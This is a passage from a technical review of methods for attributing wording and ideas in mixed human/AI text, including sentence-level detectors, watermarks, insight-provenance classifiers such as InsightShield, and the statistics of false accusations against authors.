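Judging each sentence separately doesn't avoid the problem. A cutoff of 0 would label sentences 1, 2, 3 and 5 as human and 4 and 6 as model-written. This also mislabels one sentence, but it adds two changes of writer that never happened.

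The published algorithm tests many randomly chosen stretches of the text instead of only the whole passage, and it can give long sentences more weight because their scores are less noisy. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested it on 300 documents, each with one change of writer. They measured errors with WindowDiff, which slides a window along the text and counts how often the predicted number of boundaries inside it is wrong. A perfect score is 0.

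The weighted version scored 0.19 on encyclopedia-style answers, 0.10 on news and 0.28 on stories. Lower scores are better, and classifying each sentence separately gave 0.24, 0.70 and 0.91. TextTiling, which divides texts by topic, scored between 0.29 and 0.31 without finding a boundary in any document. Compared with that, the weighted version's result for news is good, but its result for stories is barely better than reporting no boundaries.

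The same paper proves a limit on how accurately any method using the same scores can place a boundary. The worst-case error is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the average human and model scores, so halving the gap about quadruples it. If models come to write more like people, the uncertain region around each boundary will therefore grow faster than the gap shrinks.

### Who wrote a paraphrased word?

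Testing a detector requires correct labels to compare its output with, but paraphrased text has no obvious correct label. Suppose a researcher writes "We left out three replies because they were broken" and a model changes this to "We excluded three replies because they were corrupted". One could say the model wrote the whole sentence or only "excluded" and "corrupted".

HACo-Det attributes every word in a rewritten passage to the model unless the same word, in the same tense, appeared in the passage before the rewrite. Unchanged words stay with their first author, so six of the eight words in the example still count as human. But when HACo-Det labels whole sentences, it counts any rewritten sentence as model-written, including the one in the example. Su and colleagues present the word-level rule as one reasonable definition among several.

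The rule also makes perfect word-level detection impossible. Whether "because" is the researcher's word or the model's depends on the earlier draft, and a detector has only the finished sentence. Two people could reach the same sentence from different drafts, and the correct labels would differ. This may be one reason DeBERTa scores much higher by sentence (0.966) than by word (0.831), since a sentence's label depends only on whether a model touched the sentence.

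Neither definition covers who is responsible for the meaning. Changing a single word can alter that meaning, for example if the researcher had called the replies "odd" and the model had replaced the word with "corrupted".

### Short passages and frequent switches

The first realistic test came from CoAuthor, a dataset that Lee, Liang and Yang released in 2022. People wrote stories and argumentative essays with GPT-3, an early language model, which could suggest next sentences for them to accept, reject or revise. In a 2024 study of these texts, Zeng and colleagues found that detectors performed poorly because writers chose and edited the suggestions to suit their own taste, authorship changed often between neighbouring sentences, and many passages were too short to show a style.

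Later experiments support this, and Lu and colleagues provide perhaps the clearest numbers on length. They divided human texts into blocks, kept the beginning of each block and had a small open model write the rest. On stories, the AUC of their adaptive method rose from 0.72 with two-sentence blocks to 0.95 with sixteen-sentence blocks. On essays it rose only from 0.68 to 0.74, so length isn't the only difficulty.

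One example in the same paper looks much better. Lu and colleagues kept the first half of the abstract of a famous computer science paper and asked GPT-5 to finish it. Their detector labelled 204 of the 216 tokens correctly, and all 12 errors were human tokens labelled as model-written. When run on the original abstract, it flagged nothing. But a single switch in the middle of a text is about the easiest pattern to detect, and Lu and colleagues warn against treating this one case as a measure of general performance.

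Most benchmarks are closer to that example than to real writing. Their developers take human texts and have a model continue or rewrite chosen parts, so they know which parts the model produced. This process leaves out much of what writers do when they work with a model, such as rejecting a weak suggestion, rewriting half of a good one or going back to change the introduction.

Results on CoAuthor are worse. The method that scored between 0.84 and 0.89 on artificial mixtures of newer models' text scored 0.765 on CoAuthor. Lu and colleagues had trained DeBERTa on artificial mixtures of restaurant and shop reviews. It scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on other artificial mixtures but 0.491 on CoAuthor, which is no better than guessing. Methods that assign each sentence or segment to one writer also did worse than the token-level method, probably in part because a person who changes the end of a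 suggested sentence creates a boundary in the middle of it.

CoAuthor also differs from the artificial texts in its subjects and in using GPT-3, which is far older than the other models, so some of the drop could come from those differences instead of from real co-writing. A modern version of CoAuthor would help to separate these causes. It would have to record the writing as it happened, because CoAuthor's correct labels are known only from such a record.

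### When a person edits the model's text

*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by PAN, which organises shared tests in text forensics. In one part, teams had to decide whether a human or a machine had written a text, and the best system had an average score of 0.99. In the other, they had to identify which of six kinds of collaboration had produced a text. The best F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the organisers' baseline detector.

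The winning team's results varied enormously between the categories:

| How the text was made | Test texts | Share that the winner identified |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 34,509 | 63% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 43,154 | 85% |
| A model wrote it and a model disguised it as human | 25,234 | 68% |
| A person began it and a model continued | 22,802 | 74% |
| Deeply mixed | 12,500 | 95% |
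| A model wrote it and a person edited it | 2,557 | 2% |

The winner identified only 61 of the texts that a model wrote and a person edited, and no team identified even 10% of them. Random guessing among six categories would have identified about 17%. The winner labelled 39% of these texts as human work that a model had polished, which reverses the roles, and another 17% as purely human.

The teams' systems could not recognise text that a model drafted and a person then edited, although this is a very common way of working. Part of the reason is that fewer than 1,400 of the almost 289,000 training texts belonged to this category, so a system could do well overall by almost never choosing it. The result doesn't prove that human editing makes a model's text unidentifiable.

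The 95% for deeply mixed text may also overstate how well the detector works on other text of this kind. All the deeply mixed test texts came from just one of the test's nine collections. That collection consisted of news and student essays with text from a single small model, and a detector could score well by recognising its features. CoAuthor, where detection is difficult, was in the training data for this category but not in the test.

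The organisers also included 1,115 texts from their own work, such as emails, peer reviews, rebuttals to reviewers and software documentation. They had polished many of these with GPT-4o and then adapted them before using them. Every team got fewer than 48% of these texts right. The winner got 40% right, compared with 97% on a collection of peer reviews that the organisers had generated for the competition. The collection from real work is small, but of the nine collections it is the closest to ordinary mixed writing in research.

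### Separating the creator from the editor

If editing hides the original writer's choice of words, a detector could use features that editing changes less. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng et al., 2026) distinguishes the *creator*, who supplies the content and its logical order, from the *editor*, who determines the final wording. Its detector, RACE, tries to identify the creator from the structure of the argument and the editor from the style of individual clauses.

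RACE splits a text into clauses and short phrases, then uses an existing program to work out how they relate, such as whether one clause elaborates on another, contrasts with it or gives its source. These relations form a tree. A neural network combines the tree with the wording of the clauses to choose one of four labels: human text, model text, human text polished by a model, or model text altered to look human.

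The idea rests on some evidence that the relations survive editing. In the dataset that Li, Sheng and colleagues used, human writers more often attributed statements to sources and placed events in time, while models more often elaborated on what they had just written. They counted the relations in each text and compared the counts on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Human texts averaged 0.92 against their model-polished versions and 0.84 against the corresponding model-written texts. Model texts scored 0.95 against their humanized versions.

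With thresholds that kept false alarms to 1% for each label, RACE identified 84% of polished human texts and 75% of humanized model texts. It averaged 83% across the four labels, compared with 80% for the best of the 12 other detectors. However, in the main test, different versions of the same original text could appear in both the training and test data, which may have made the task easier.

RACE did much worse on kinds of writing that were missing from its training data. Its average fell to 76% on scientific papers, 60% on essays, 44% on news and 31% on creative writing. The relatively good result for papers is encouraging for using RACE on research articles, which tend to have a standard structure.

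RACE may not solve the problem of human editing either. Li, Sheng and colleagues describe humanized text as text that people have edited, but Bevendorff and colleagues, who used the same dataset, say that models produced most of its humanized texts. People edited only 250 texts, all in a separate group. Models may well disguise text by changing its wording but not its structure, while a researcher editing a draft often moves paragraphs and removes arguments. Li, Sheng and colleagues advise against acting on RACE's results without a manual check.

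The creator RACE identifies may also not be the person who had the idea. A researcher might explain an argument to a model in fragments and ask it to organise them. RACE would presumably detect a model's structure and label the model as the creator.

### Why code is harder than prose

Code gives a detector less to work with. In the invented case, the line that skipped empty replies might be

    replies = [r for r in replies if r]

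Many Python programmers and most models would write exactly this line, because Python's rules determine much of it and the name "replies" was already chosen earlier in the program.

Programmers also remove much of the variation that does exist. They commonly run a *formatter*, a program that rewrites code in a standard layout, so spacing, line breaks and often quotation marks are the same whoever typed them. Many projects also have conventions for names and comments. A model given the rest of the program will usually follow them, so its code resembles the human code around it.

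*Refactoring*, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, causes a different problem. Suppose an agent writes a long function and the researcher splits it into three, renames the variables and moves one part to another file. The lines no longer match the agent's original lines, but most of the logic is still the agent's. As with paraphrased words, a rule like HACo-Det's would give an odd result, because renaming a variable would make a line partly the researcher's even if she never thought about what the line does.

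The results so far are poor. On HybridCodeAuthorship, a benchmark for finding the model-written parts of mixed programs, the best F1 score is 0.48 when detectors label individual lines and 0.56 when they label larger chunks. A detector whose precision and recall were both 0.48 would miss more than half of the model-written lines, and more than half of the lines it flagged would be human-written. That is far too inaccurate to establish who wrote one faulty line. The higher score for chunks fits the pattern in prose, where detectors also do better with more text.

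Comments, the handling of unlikely errors and the choice of library may still provide some evidence of who wrote the code. But these are features of a function or a whole file, so they are least useful for a one-line change like the one in the invented case.

Identifying *which* model wrote some code is harder than detecting that a model wrote it, because a classifier can only choose among the models it was trained on, and developers keep releasing new ones. Telling human from machine is also less reliable when the model is new. Bevendorff and colleagues, citing earlier work on prose, note that OpenAI's o1 was much harder to detect when detectors had been trained only on other models. An agent may also call several models while working on one program, so more than one model may have written a file.

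### Watermarks

The methods above look for incidental traces of a model's writing. A *watermark* is a pattern that a developer deliberately adds to a model's output, usually as the model generates it. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the right key can test for it.

The best known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, works as follows:

1. Before the model chooses each token, a secret key and the previous token determine a random division of the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" half.
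2. The system raises the probabilities of the green tokens slightly.
3. To test a text, the detector recreates the divisions and counts the green tokens.

A writer who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about half of the time. For a text of T tokens with G green ones, the standard test is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose a 200-token passage contains 130 green tokens, 30 more than expected without a watermark. Then z = 30/7.07 = 4.2, and the chance of so many green tokens without a watermark is less than 1 in 50,000. The false positive rate follows from how the watermark works and doesn't depend on how a particular person writes, which is a major advantage over other detectors. Repeated phrases need some care because the same pair of tokens always gives the same colour.

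Mixed text weakens the signal. If the same passage is part of a 1,000-token document and a person wrote the other 800 tokens, the expected total is 530 green tokens, and z falls to 1.9. About 1 in 35 unwatermarked documents would score that high by chance. A detector can look for the passage by testing shorter stretches of the document, but it must then use a stricter threshold, because testing many stretches makes a high score by chance more likely. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite two studies that combine watermarks with change-point detection to find watermarked segments. A watermark can therefore be located in mixed text if the segment is long enough, but a single 20-token sentence with the same proportion of green tokens would have a z of only 1.3.

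Editing also weakens the watermark. Suppose a person replaces a quarter of the words in the 200-token passage at random. Each replacement removes one watermarked token and changes the division for the token after it. Only about 56% of the tokens (0.75 × 0.75) are then unchanged and follow an unchanged token. The expected z falls from 4.2 to 2.4, a score that roughly 1 in 100 unwatermarked texts would reach by chance.

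*EntroBench* (2026) tested watermarks under realistic use and found that ordinary user behaviour can substantially weaken them, even when users are not trying to hide anything. This matters for research because authors routinely shorten, rearrange and correct model output. PAN's *Text Watermarking* (2026) competition tests whether watermarks survive such changes. Teams insert a watermark into existing political speeches, the organisers alter the marked texts, and each team's detector then checks the altered texts for the mark.

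*Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared six watermarking techniques with two automatic detectors, using six sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, and found neither approach consistently better. The automatic detectors did better on short texts, while the watermarks held up better when someone had replaced individual words. Both conditions are common in research writing that mixes human and AI text.

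A watermark also works only if the model's developer adds it. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out, and a test for one company's watermark will not detect text from another company's model. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text. When a test finds a watermark, it identifies only the source of the wording, so a model's translation of a scientist's own argument would carry the watermark throughout.

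Code is particularly hard to watermark because it has low *entropy*, meaning that the model has little choice about the next token. Suppose the watermark multiplies the odds of green tokens by 7.4, a typical strength. If two tokens are equally likely and one of them is green, the model will choose the green one 88% of the time. But if the correct token has a probability of 99% and is red, the model will still choose it at least 93% of the time. In the line that skips empty replies, almost every token after the first few is similarly predictable, and even a long program may contain few tokens that carry the watermark.

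Developers can make a watermark easier to detect by raising the probabilities of green tokens further. *EntroBench* found a trade-off between detectability and output quality that varied with the task and the entropy of the text. A stronger watermark might produce a slightly unusual word in prose, whereas in code it might replace the only token that works.

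## Finding who supplied an idea after the wording has changed

*Insight provenance* means who supplied the idea a sentence expresses, regardless of who worded it. Watermarks and most detectors can't show this. RACE labels a whole text, so it can't separate a peer reviewer's own points from those a model added. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* and tried to identify the source of the idea in each sentence of a peer review. Their detector does better than chance, but much less well than its best scores suggest.

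### Reviews with a known source

Peer reviews are a convenient place to start because they consist largely of separate points about a paper that anyone can consult. Zou and colleagues collected 4,057 papers and 12,660 human reviews, mostly from the machine learning conference ICLR between 2017 and 2021. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produce further reviews. The resulting dataset, InsightTrace, has four levels of model involvement:

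1. A person wrote the review.
2. A model paraphrased the whole human review.
3. A model received three to five weaknesses, copied word for word from the human review, and developed them into a full review with the paper at hand.
4. A model wrote a review from the paper alone.

Every sentence at level 1 counts as a human insight and every sentence at level 4 as an AI insight. At the two levels in between, the level alone doesn't show who supplied each idea, because a model may add a point of its own even while polishing. For these levels, GPT-4o compared each sentence with the human text that the model had worked from. It labelled the sentence *human* if that text fully implied it, *hybrid* if the text implied part of it, and *AI* if it implied none of it.

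Suppose a reviewer of the invented paper on refusals wrote, "The paper doesn't say how many replies were empty." If a model then wrote, "The manuscript omits the number of empty responses", its comment would be labelled human. "The manuscript omits the number of empty responses, which could bias the comparison if one chatbot returns more of them" would be labelled hybrid. "The authors should test more chatbots" would be labelled AI.

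GPT-4o labelled 82–91% of the paraphrased sentences human and 69–86% of the expanded ones hybrid, depending on the model. The pattern is plausible, but Zou and colleagues don't report checking the labels against human judgement. If GPT-4o misses that a sentence follows from a reviewer's terse remark, it will credit the reviewer's idea to AI.

Reviewers before 2022 are very unlikely to have used a language model, so the human labels are fairly reliable. But the reviews had been public for years when developers trained the three models, so some "AI insights" may be human criticisms that a model reproduced from its training data.

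### Learning everything, then unlearning the wording

The detector, InsightShield, takes as input the paper, the sentence to be labeled and the sentences on either side. A language model turns this text into a list of 8,192 numbers, and small classifiers predict the labels from them.

In stage 1 of training, one classifier learns to predict who supplied the idea and another learns to predict who did the wording. Both use the same numbers from the language model, which learns to encode any useful clue in them. By the end of the stage, the wording classifier is right about 96% of the time. This is a problem because every human-written sentence in the data also expresses a human insight, so a program can correctly attribute many of the ideas just by recognising human prose.

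In stage 2, Zou and colleagues freeze the language model and both classifiers, and train a small new network that adjusts the numbers. A new classifier must still be able to tell from the adjusted numbers who supplied the idea, but the two old classifiers should be reduced to guessing. Training minimises

loss = error of the new classifier + λ × (confidence of the old idea classifier + confidence of the old wording classifier)

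"Confidence" here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even guess. If the old wording classifier gives a 96% probability that a model did the wording, this adds 0.94 to the sum in brackets, while a 50% probability adds nothing. The weight λ rises from 0 towards 1 during training so that the new classifier can learn its task first. Training also confuses the old idea classifier, because that classifier probably relied on wording.

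This doesn't prove that the clues about wording are gone. The adjusted numbers fool two particular classifiers, but a new one might still find the clues, and Zou and colleagues don't report testing one.

### How much of the score comes from ideas

They tested InsightShield on rewritten sentences. GPT-4o first removed signs of style, such as "I", "moreover" and hedging words, then reduced each sentence to a plain statement of 12 to 18 words. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the three labels and weighted by how common each label is. The last row shows the score for labeling every sentence as human.

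| | GPT-4o | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightShield, original wording | 94 | 93 | 92 |
| InsightShield, style neutralised | 79 | 78 | 70 |
| InsightShield, plain statements | 67 | 66 | 68 |
| RACE, plain statements | 66 | 67 | 55 |
| Calling every sentence human | 40 | 51 | 33 |

Without stage 2, InsightShield scored only 47–58 on the plain statements, so stage 2 helps. But it isn't clear that it helps by removing clues about wording, because it also raised the score on Gemini's original wording, where those clues should have been useful, from 74 to 93.

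The scores of 92–94 are weak evidence that a program can identify who supplied an idea. In the GPT-4o test set, almost all hybrid insights come from level 3 and almost all AI insights from level 4, so a program that recognised only which level a review came from could label about 92% of the sentences correctly.

The scores of 66–68 also reflect more than idea detection. Zou and colleagues left the original human reviews unchanged in both rewritten tests, so at least a quarter of the sentences kept their human wording. All of those sentences count as human insights, so recognising human prose still helped. But the plain statements left out recommendations, comparisons and references to numbered tables, which are part of what a criticism says. Some of the fall in scores may come from losing this real evidence about the idea.

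InsightShield also relies heavily on neighbouring sentences. Consecutive sentences tend to have the same source, and the sentence after an AI insight is another AI insight 96% of the time. On the original wording, InsightShield had an F1 score of 0.96 where the sentences on either side shared a source, but only 0.53 where they had different sources. Hiding the neighbours raised the lower score only to 0.55.

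Zou and colleagues then swapped the real neighbours for sentences from unrelated reviews. The score stayed at 0.93 when the new neighbours had the same source as the target sentence, but fell to 0.32 when they had a different source. This dependence on neighbours is a serious weakness for attribution, because the hard cases in mixed work are often single points that one contributor added to the other's passage.

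### What separates human and AI insights

GPT-4o also sorted the insights by the information somebody would need to produce them:

| What the insight requires | Human | Hybrid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General remarks that need no access to the paper | 18.0% | 29.8% | 44.5% |
| Something the paper states | 21.9% | 28.5% | 38.6% |
| Reasoning from the paper's evidence | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Knowledge from outside the paper | 28.0% | 13.0% | 2.7% |
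| Judgement from experience | 28.9% | 25.3% | 11.1% |

The third row is perhaps the most surprising. Human reviewers brought in something from outside the paper more often than the models did, such as an earlier result or a sense of what counts as a fair comparison. They didn't seem to reason more deeply about the paper itself.

If human and AI insights were equally common, an insight that needed outside knowledge would have a 91% chance of being human (28.0 / 30.7). Most insights are harder to attribute. Someone who knew only an insight's row in the table and always guessed the likelier source would be right about 72% of the time. A reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether a human or an AI thought of a remark such as "The paper has no ablation experiments" (tests that remove one part of a system at a time).

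Human insights also pointed to a specific table, equation, section or cited work more often (23.4% against 4.3%). But this clue seems to depend on the model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 referred to figures, tables and sections far more than human reviewers did, while Llama 4 rarely did.

The difference in sources doesn't necessarily mean a difference in quality. Among claims a reader could verify, 34% were wrong in the human reviews and 25% in the reviews that models wrote alone. However, these figures come from three AI judges, who agreed very little about which claims were correct.

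### Models that search the literature

The models in InsightTrace saw only the paper, while the human reviewers could look things up. The gap between 28.0% and 2.7% is therefore partly due to this difference in access.

AI reviewers in actual use often have access to related work as well as the paper under review. In late 2025, the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how one stage of the review system searches the web for related work. *OpenNovelty* (2026) presents a system that judges a paper's novelty by comparing its claims with the full text of papers it retrieves.

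*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what such reviewers contribute. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that human reviewers and three AI models had made of 82 papers. The models could search the web and read the papers' code, and the scientists found them unusually diligent about checking specialised literature. This part of the signal would therefore probably be lost with models that can search. If such a model used outside knowledge as often as people do, the 91% chance above would fall to 50%.

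Judgement from experience may last longer. The scientists most often complained that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a field's norms. One AI reviewer criticised a particle physics paper for not releasing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, although CERN normally keeps that material internal. But a developer could give a model many of these norms in writing.

AI reviewers tend to raise the same points as each other, a signal that might hold up better when models can search. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. The AI reviewers could all search, but they also wrote at most five criticisms each, which may have pushed them towards the same major issues. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous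 Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller gap on a measure of overall similarity, with AI reviews of the same paper scoring 0.882 and human ones 0.811.

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) uses this tendency to detect AI-generated reviews. It compares the claims in a review with those in three AI reviews of the same paper, and combines the result with features of the wording. It identified 91% of fully AI-generated reviews and misclassified fewer than 3.5% of polished human reviews as AI-generated. Its detection rate fell to 67% on reviews from models that weren't in its training data. It classifies whole reviews, so it can't attribute individual points. Duarte and colleagues warn that future models may have original insights, which would weaken the signal.

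### When a person rewrites an AI's idea

InsightTrace has no AI-written reviews that a person then edited because, Zou and colleagues explain, reviewers might edit unnaturally if they knew researchers would study their edits. This gap matters because people can easily edit an AI's text to present its idea as their own, and no system in PAN's competition could recognise text that a model wrote and a person edited.

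In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a detector to classify whether a document's ideas came from a person or an AI. A language model reduces each document to an outline of its points, and the detector receives only the outline. They trained it on a million web documents labeled by Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and assumed that whoever wrote a document also supplied its ideas.

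In one test, models wrote documents from human plans of increasing detail. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents as containing AI ideas when the plan was only a topic, and 7% when it was a full outline. When AI wrote the plans, it flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so longer plans alone don't explain the drop.

In the other test, people wrote 50 short stories from outlines of AI-generated stories. IdeaLens flagged 68% of them and Pangram only 8%. This is good evidence that AI ideas can remain detectable in entirely human prose. But the writers had to follow the outlines, and the stories that IdeaLens missed generally added new events or details. A researcher who works on an AI's suggestion for a month will probably add much more. IdeaLens also has only two labels, and Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cleanly handle ideas that came from both a person and an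 AI.

### From reviews to hypotheses and experimental designs

The closest test on research ideas is in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2025). Models extracted the research problem from 846 computer science papers and proposed their own solutions. Models then summarised the human and AI solutions and paraphrased them repeatedly. The best F1 score for telling the two apart fell from 92 after the first stage to 65 after the fifth, where guessing would get about 50. Even 65 may overstate how well classifiers can identify who supplied an idea, because they might partly be detecting that the human solutions had been tested and refined for publication, while the AI solutions were untested proposals.

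A version of InsightShield for hypotheses and experimental designs would first need examples with reliable labels. Researchers could write down their hypotheses and planned methods before consulting a model, then save the whole conversation. A tool like CoTrace could identify who proposed what, and people could check a sample of its labels.

The detector would also need something to compare an idea with. A review can be compared with the paper it reviews, but a hypothesis has no single source document. The nearest equivalent would be everything each contributor could have drawn on at the time, including the literature, the laboratory's notes and unpublished results, and whatever the model retrieved in its searches. Without the laboratory's notes, a detector might credit the model with an idea from last week's group meeting.

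Experimental designs are also hard to attribute because they combine many choices. In the invented case, these include the 500 requests, the definition of a refusal and the treatment of empty replies. Each choice needs its own label, because whoever chose the requests may not have decided how to treat empty replies. Many such choices are also standard practice, which makes them as hard to attribute as the remark about ablation experiments.

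A convincing test would use models that can search and that the detector hasn't seen in training. It would include AI proposals that people had reworked, and designs in which some choices came from people and others from AI. It would also report how often the detector credits a person's idea to AI, because an average F1 score can hide that error. Scoring the test would require a record of who proposed what in each project, so those projects wouldn't need a detector.

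## What a detector result can prove about one author

When nobody has kept a record of who wrote what, editors and universities sometimes use a detector. A high score can be good evidence that a model produced some of the wording. It is much weaker evidence that a particular author broke a rule, and almost no evidence of who is responsible for an error.

### From a score to an accusation

Suppose the journal that published the invented paper on refusals runs it through a detector after the error comes to light, and the result is "98% AI-generated". Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that this number could be the probability that a model wrote the paper, the share of sentences that look model-written, or a raw score rescaled to look like a percentage. The editor wants the probability, but no detector can calculate it without assuming how common model-written papers are.

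Schnell also separates the steps from a detector score to a penalty: the text resembles a model's output, a model produced it, this person used a model, and this person broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence. In the invented case, the early steps would be partly right, because an agent drafted the text and the researcher rewrote it. Whether she broke a rule depends on what the journal allowed.

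Better detectors can't remove all the doubt, because people and models sometimes write the same things. If human and model texts are equally common, the lowest average error that any detector can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if people and models produce every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. If TV is 0.9, even the best possible detector will be wrong 5% of the time. To be certain about one paper, an editor would need a text that no person could have written.

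### What a flag is worth

Take a detector that catches 90% of model-written texts, and run it on 1,000 texts:

| Share that a model wrote | False positive rate | Model texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 180 | 8 | 96% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| 20% | 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 2% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

In the second row, over a third of the flags are wrong because model-written texts are rare. The last two rows apply to authors whose style resembles a model's. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of human texts in that style, a flag on a text in that style is much weaker evidence of model authorship than the advertised 1% rate suggests.

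An editor rarely knows what share of the journal's submissions are model-written, because nobody has counted them. The editor also rarely knows how often the detector wrongly flags writers like the accused author, because a published false positive rate is an average over writers who may be quite unlike that author.

Other evidence can make up for this. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds that a model wrote the text by 90. In the second row, the odds go from 1:49 to about 1.8:1. An editor who has already found invented references in the paper would start from much higher odds, and the same flag would then be fairly convincing.

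### One author, many sentences

A detector that labels every sentence gets many chances to be wrong about the same person. If a researcher writes 200 sentences without any help, and the detector has an independent 1% chance of flagging each one, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The average paper of this kind would have two flagged sentences. To reduce the chance of any false flag in the paper to 1%, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 20,000 per sentence. The chance of a false flag also rises when a detector checks several documents by one person. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT were higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits more than one.

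One way to reduce false accusations is to ignore isolated flags and act only when a detector flags most of a paper. If errors are independent and each of 30 passages has a 3% chance of a false flag, the chance that the detector wrongly flags at least half of them is less than one in a trillion.

But errors on one author's text probably aren't independent, because the same person's style runs through all of it. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 20% of the sentences by 1 author in 20 and none by the others, which gives the same 1% average. A 200-sentence paper by one of the affected authors would then have about 40 flagged sentences, which would seem like overwhelming evidence to someone who looked at it.

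### Finding the human lines in mostly automated work

The detectors in the examples so far look for model text among human text. When AI does most of the work, people may instead want to know which lines the researcher wrote herself.

Suppose a program has 1,000 lines, of which AI wrote 950. A detector catches 95% of the AI-written lines and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. It misses about 47 AI-written lines and leaves nearly all 50 human-written lines unflagged. So it labels about 97 lines as human-written, but AI wrote nearly half of them.

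When the detector flags a line as AI-written, it is right 99.9% of the time, but the open question is which lines the human wrote. For 95% of its "human" labels to be right, it would have to catch about 99.7% of the AI-written lines, and real detectors for code catch far fewer than 95% of them.

Detection is therefore weakest at finding the human part of mostly automated work. If a researcher wrote 50 crucial lines, a detector couldn't prove that she wrote them or show a reader which lines they were.

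### Errors on real authors

The leading commercial detectors now rarely mistake human text from before ChatGPT for AI writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 306 research abstracts from 2013–15, and neither flagged any. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1%. The study of admissions essays also found very low false-positive rates, but GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the count included "mixed" and low-confidence labels.

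Detectors make more mistakes on human writing that a model has polished. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models improve the grammar and clarity of peer reviews from 2017 or earlier while preserving the content, which several conferences allow reviewers to do. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as fully AI-written and GPTZero labelled 3.4%, compared with 0% and 1% before polishing.

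The machine learning conference NeurIPS had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished in this way, a 3% rate would mean about 2,250 false accusations. The rate depended on the model used for polishing. For Pangram, it ranged from 0.5% with GPT-5 to 5.5% with a Qwen model, and a reviewer choosing between them would have no reason to expect a difference.

A stricter threshold may not help. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents a newer detector with a threshold meant to flag only 0.005% of human texts. The detector flagged none of the unpolished human reviews in the same collection, but it still frequently labelled polished ones as AI.

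Karr and colleagues found much higher rates. When a Gemini model refined the 306 older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38%. However, the prompt asked for more human-sounding prose and required at least some changes, so the task went beyond correcting grammar. Karr and colleagues also counted every score of 0.5 or more, while Saha and colleagues counted only the "AI" label and not "mixed". GPTZero labeled only about a tenth of the polished reviews in Saha and colleagues' study "human", so the flag rate depends heavily on which labels are counted.

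Evidence on whether AI detectors disadvantage second-language writers is mixed. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native writers as AI-generated. Schnell also cites Jiang, Hao and colleagues, who developed detectors for a single standardised exam and found no disadvantage for non-native writers.

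*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) has the largest recent dataset, with 135,389 academic documents by second-language writers, each before and after professional editing. On the documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 openly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. This range doesn't measure bias against second-language writers, because the study had no native writers for comparison and a detector that flags everything probably has a badly chosen threshold.

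The effect of editing is more informative, because the author and the content stayed the same. On the same older documents, human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32%, but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Hiring an editor could therefore make a researcher more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on which detector the journal uses. The study didn't cover commercial detectors, and one of its three authors works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

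Detectors also miss a lot of AI-written text. In the Saha study, Fast-DetectGPT caught nearly all the AI reviews by older models, but only about 70% of those made with newer models and more varied prompts. Classifiers that Saha and colleagues trained on reviews did poorly on text from models missing from the training data.

Paraphrasing tools that try to make text look human lower detection further, but it is unclear by how much. Pangram still labelled 93% of paraphrased AI reviews as AI or mixed, whereas Karr and colleagues found that it and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4% of paraphrased AI abstracts. They didn't check whether the paraphrased abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some might have been useless to someone trying to hide AI use. Even so, someone who openly uses AI to polish their own writing can be more likely to be flagged than someone who disguises AI-written text.

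### Correcting the errors for a whole literature

The same errors do much less damage when the question is how much AI text a whole literature contains. If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can correct the total with the Rogan–Gladen adjustment:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Sensitivity is another word for recall. In the first row of the table above, the detector flagged 188 of 1,000 texts, or 18.8%. The formula gives (0.188 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.20, which matches the true share exactly. But 8 of the 188 authors were flagged wrongly, and the formula can't show which ones.

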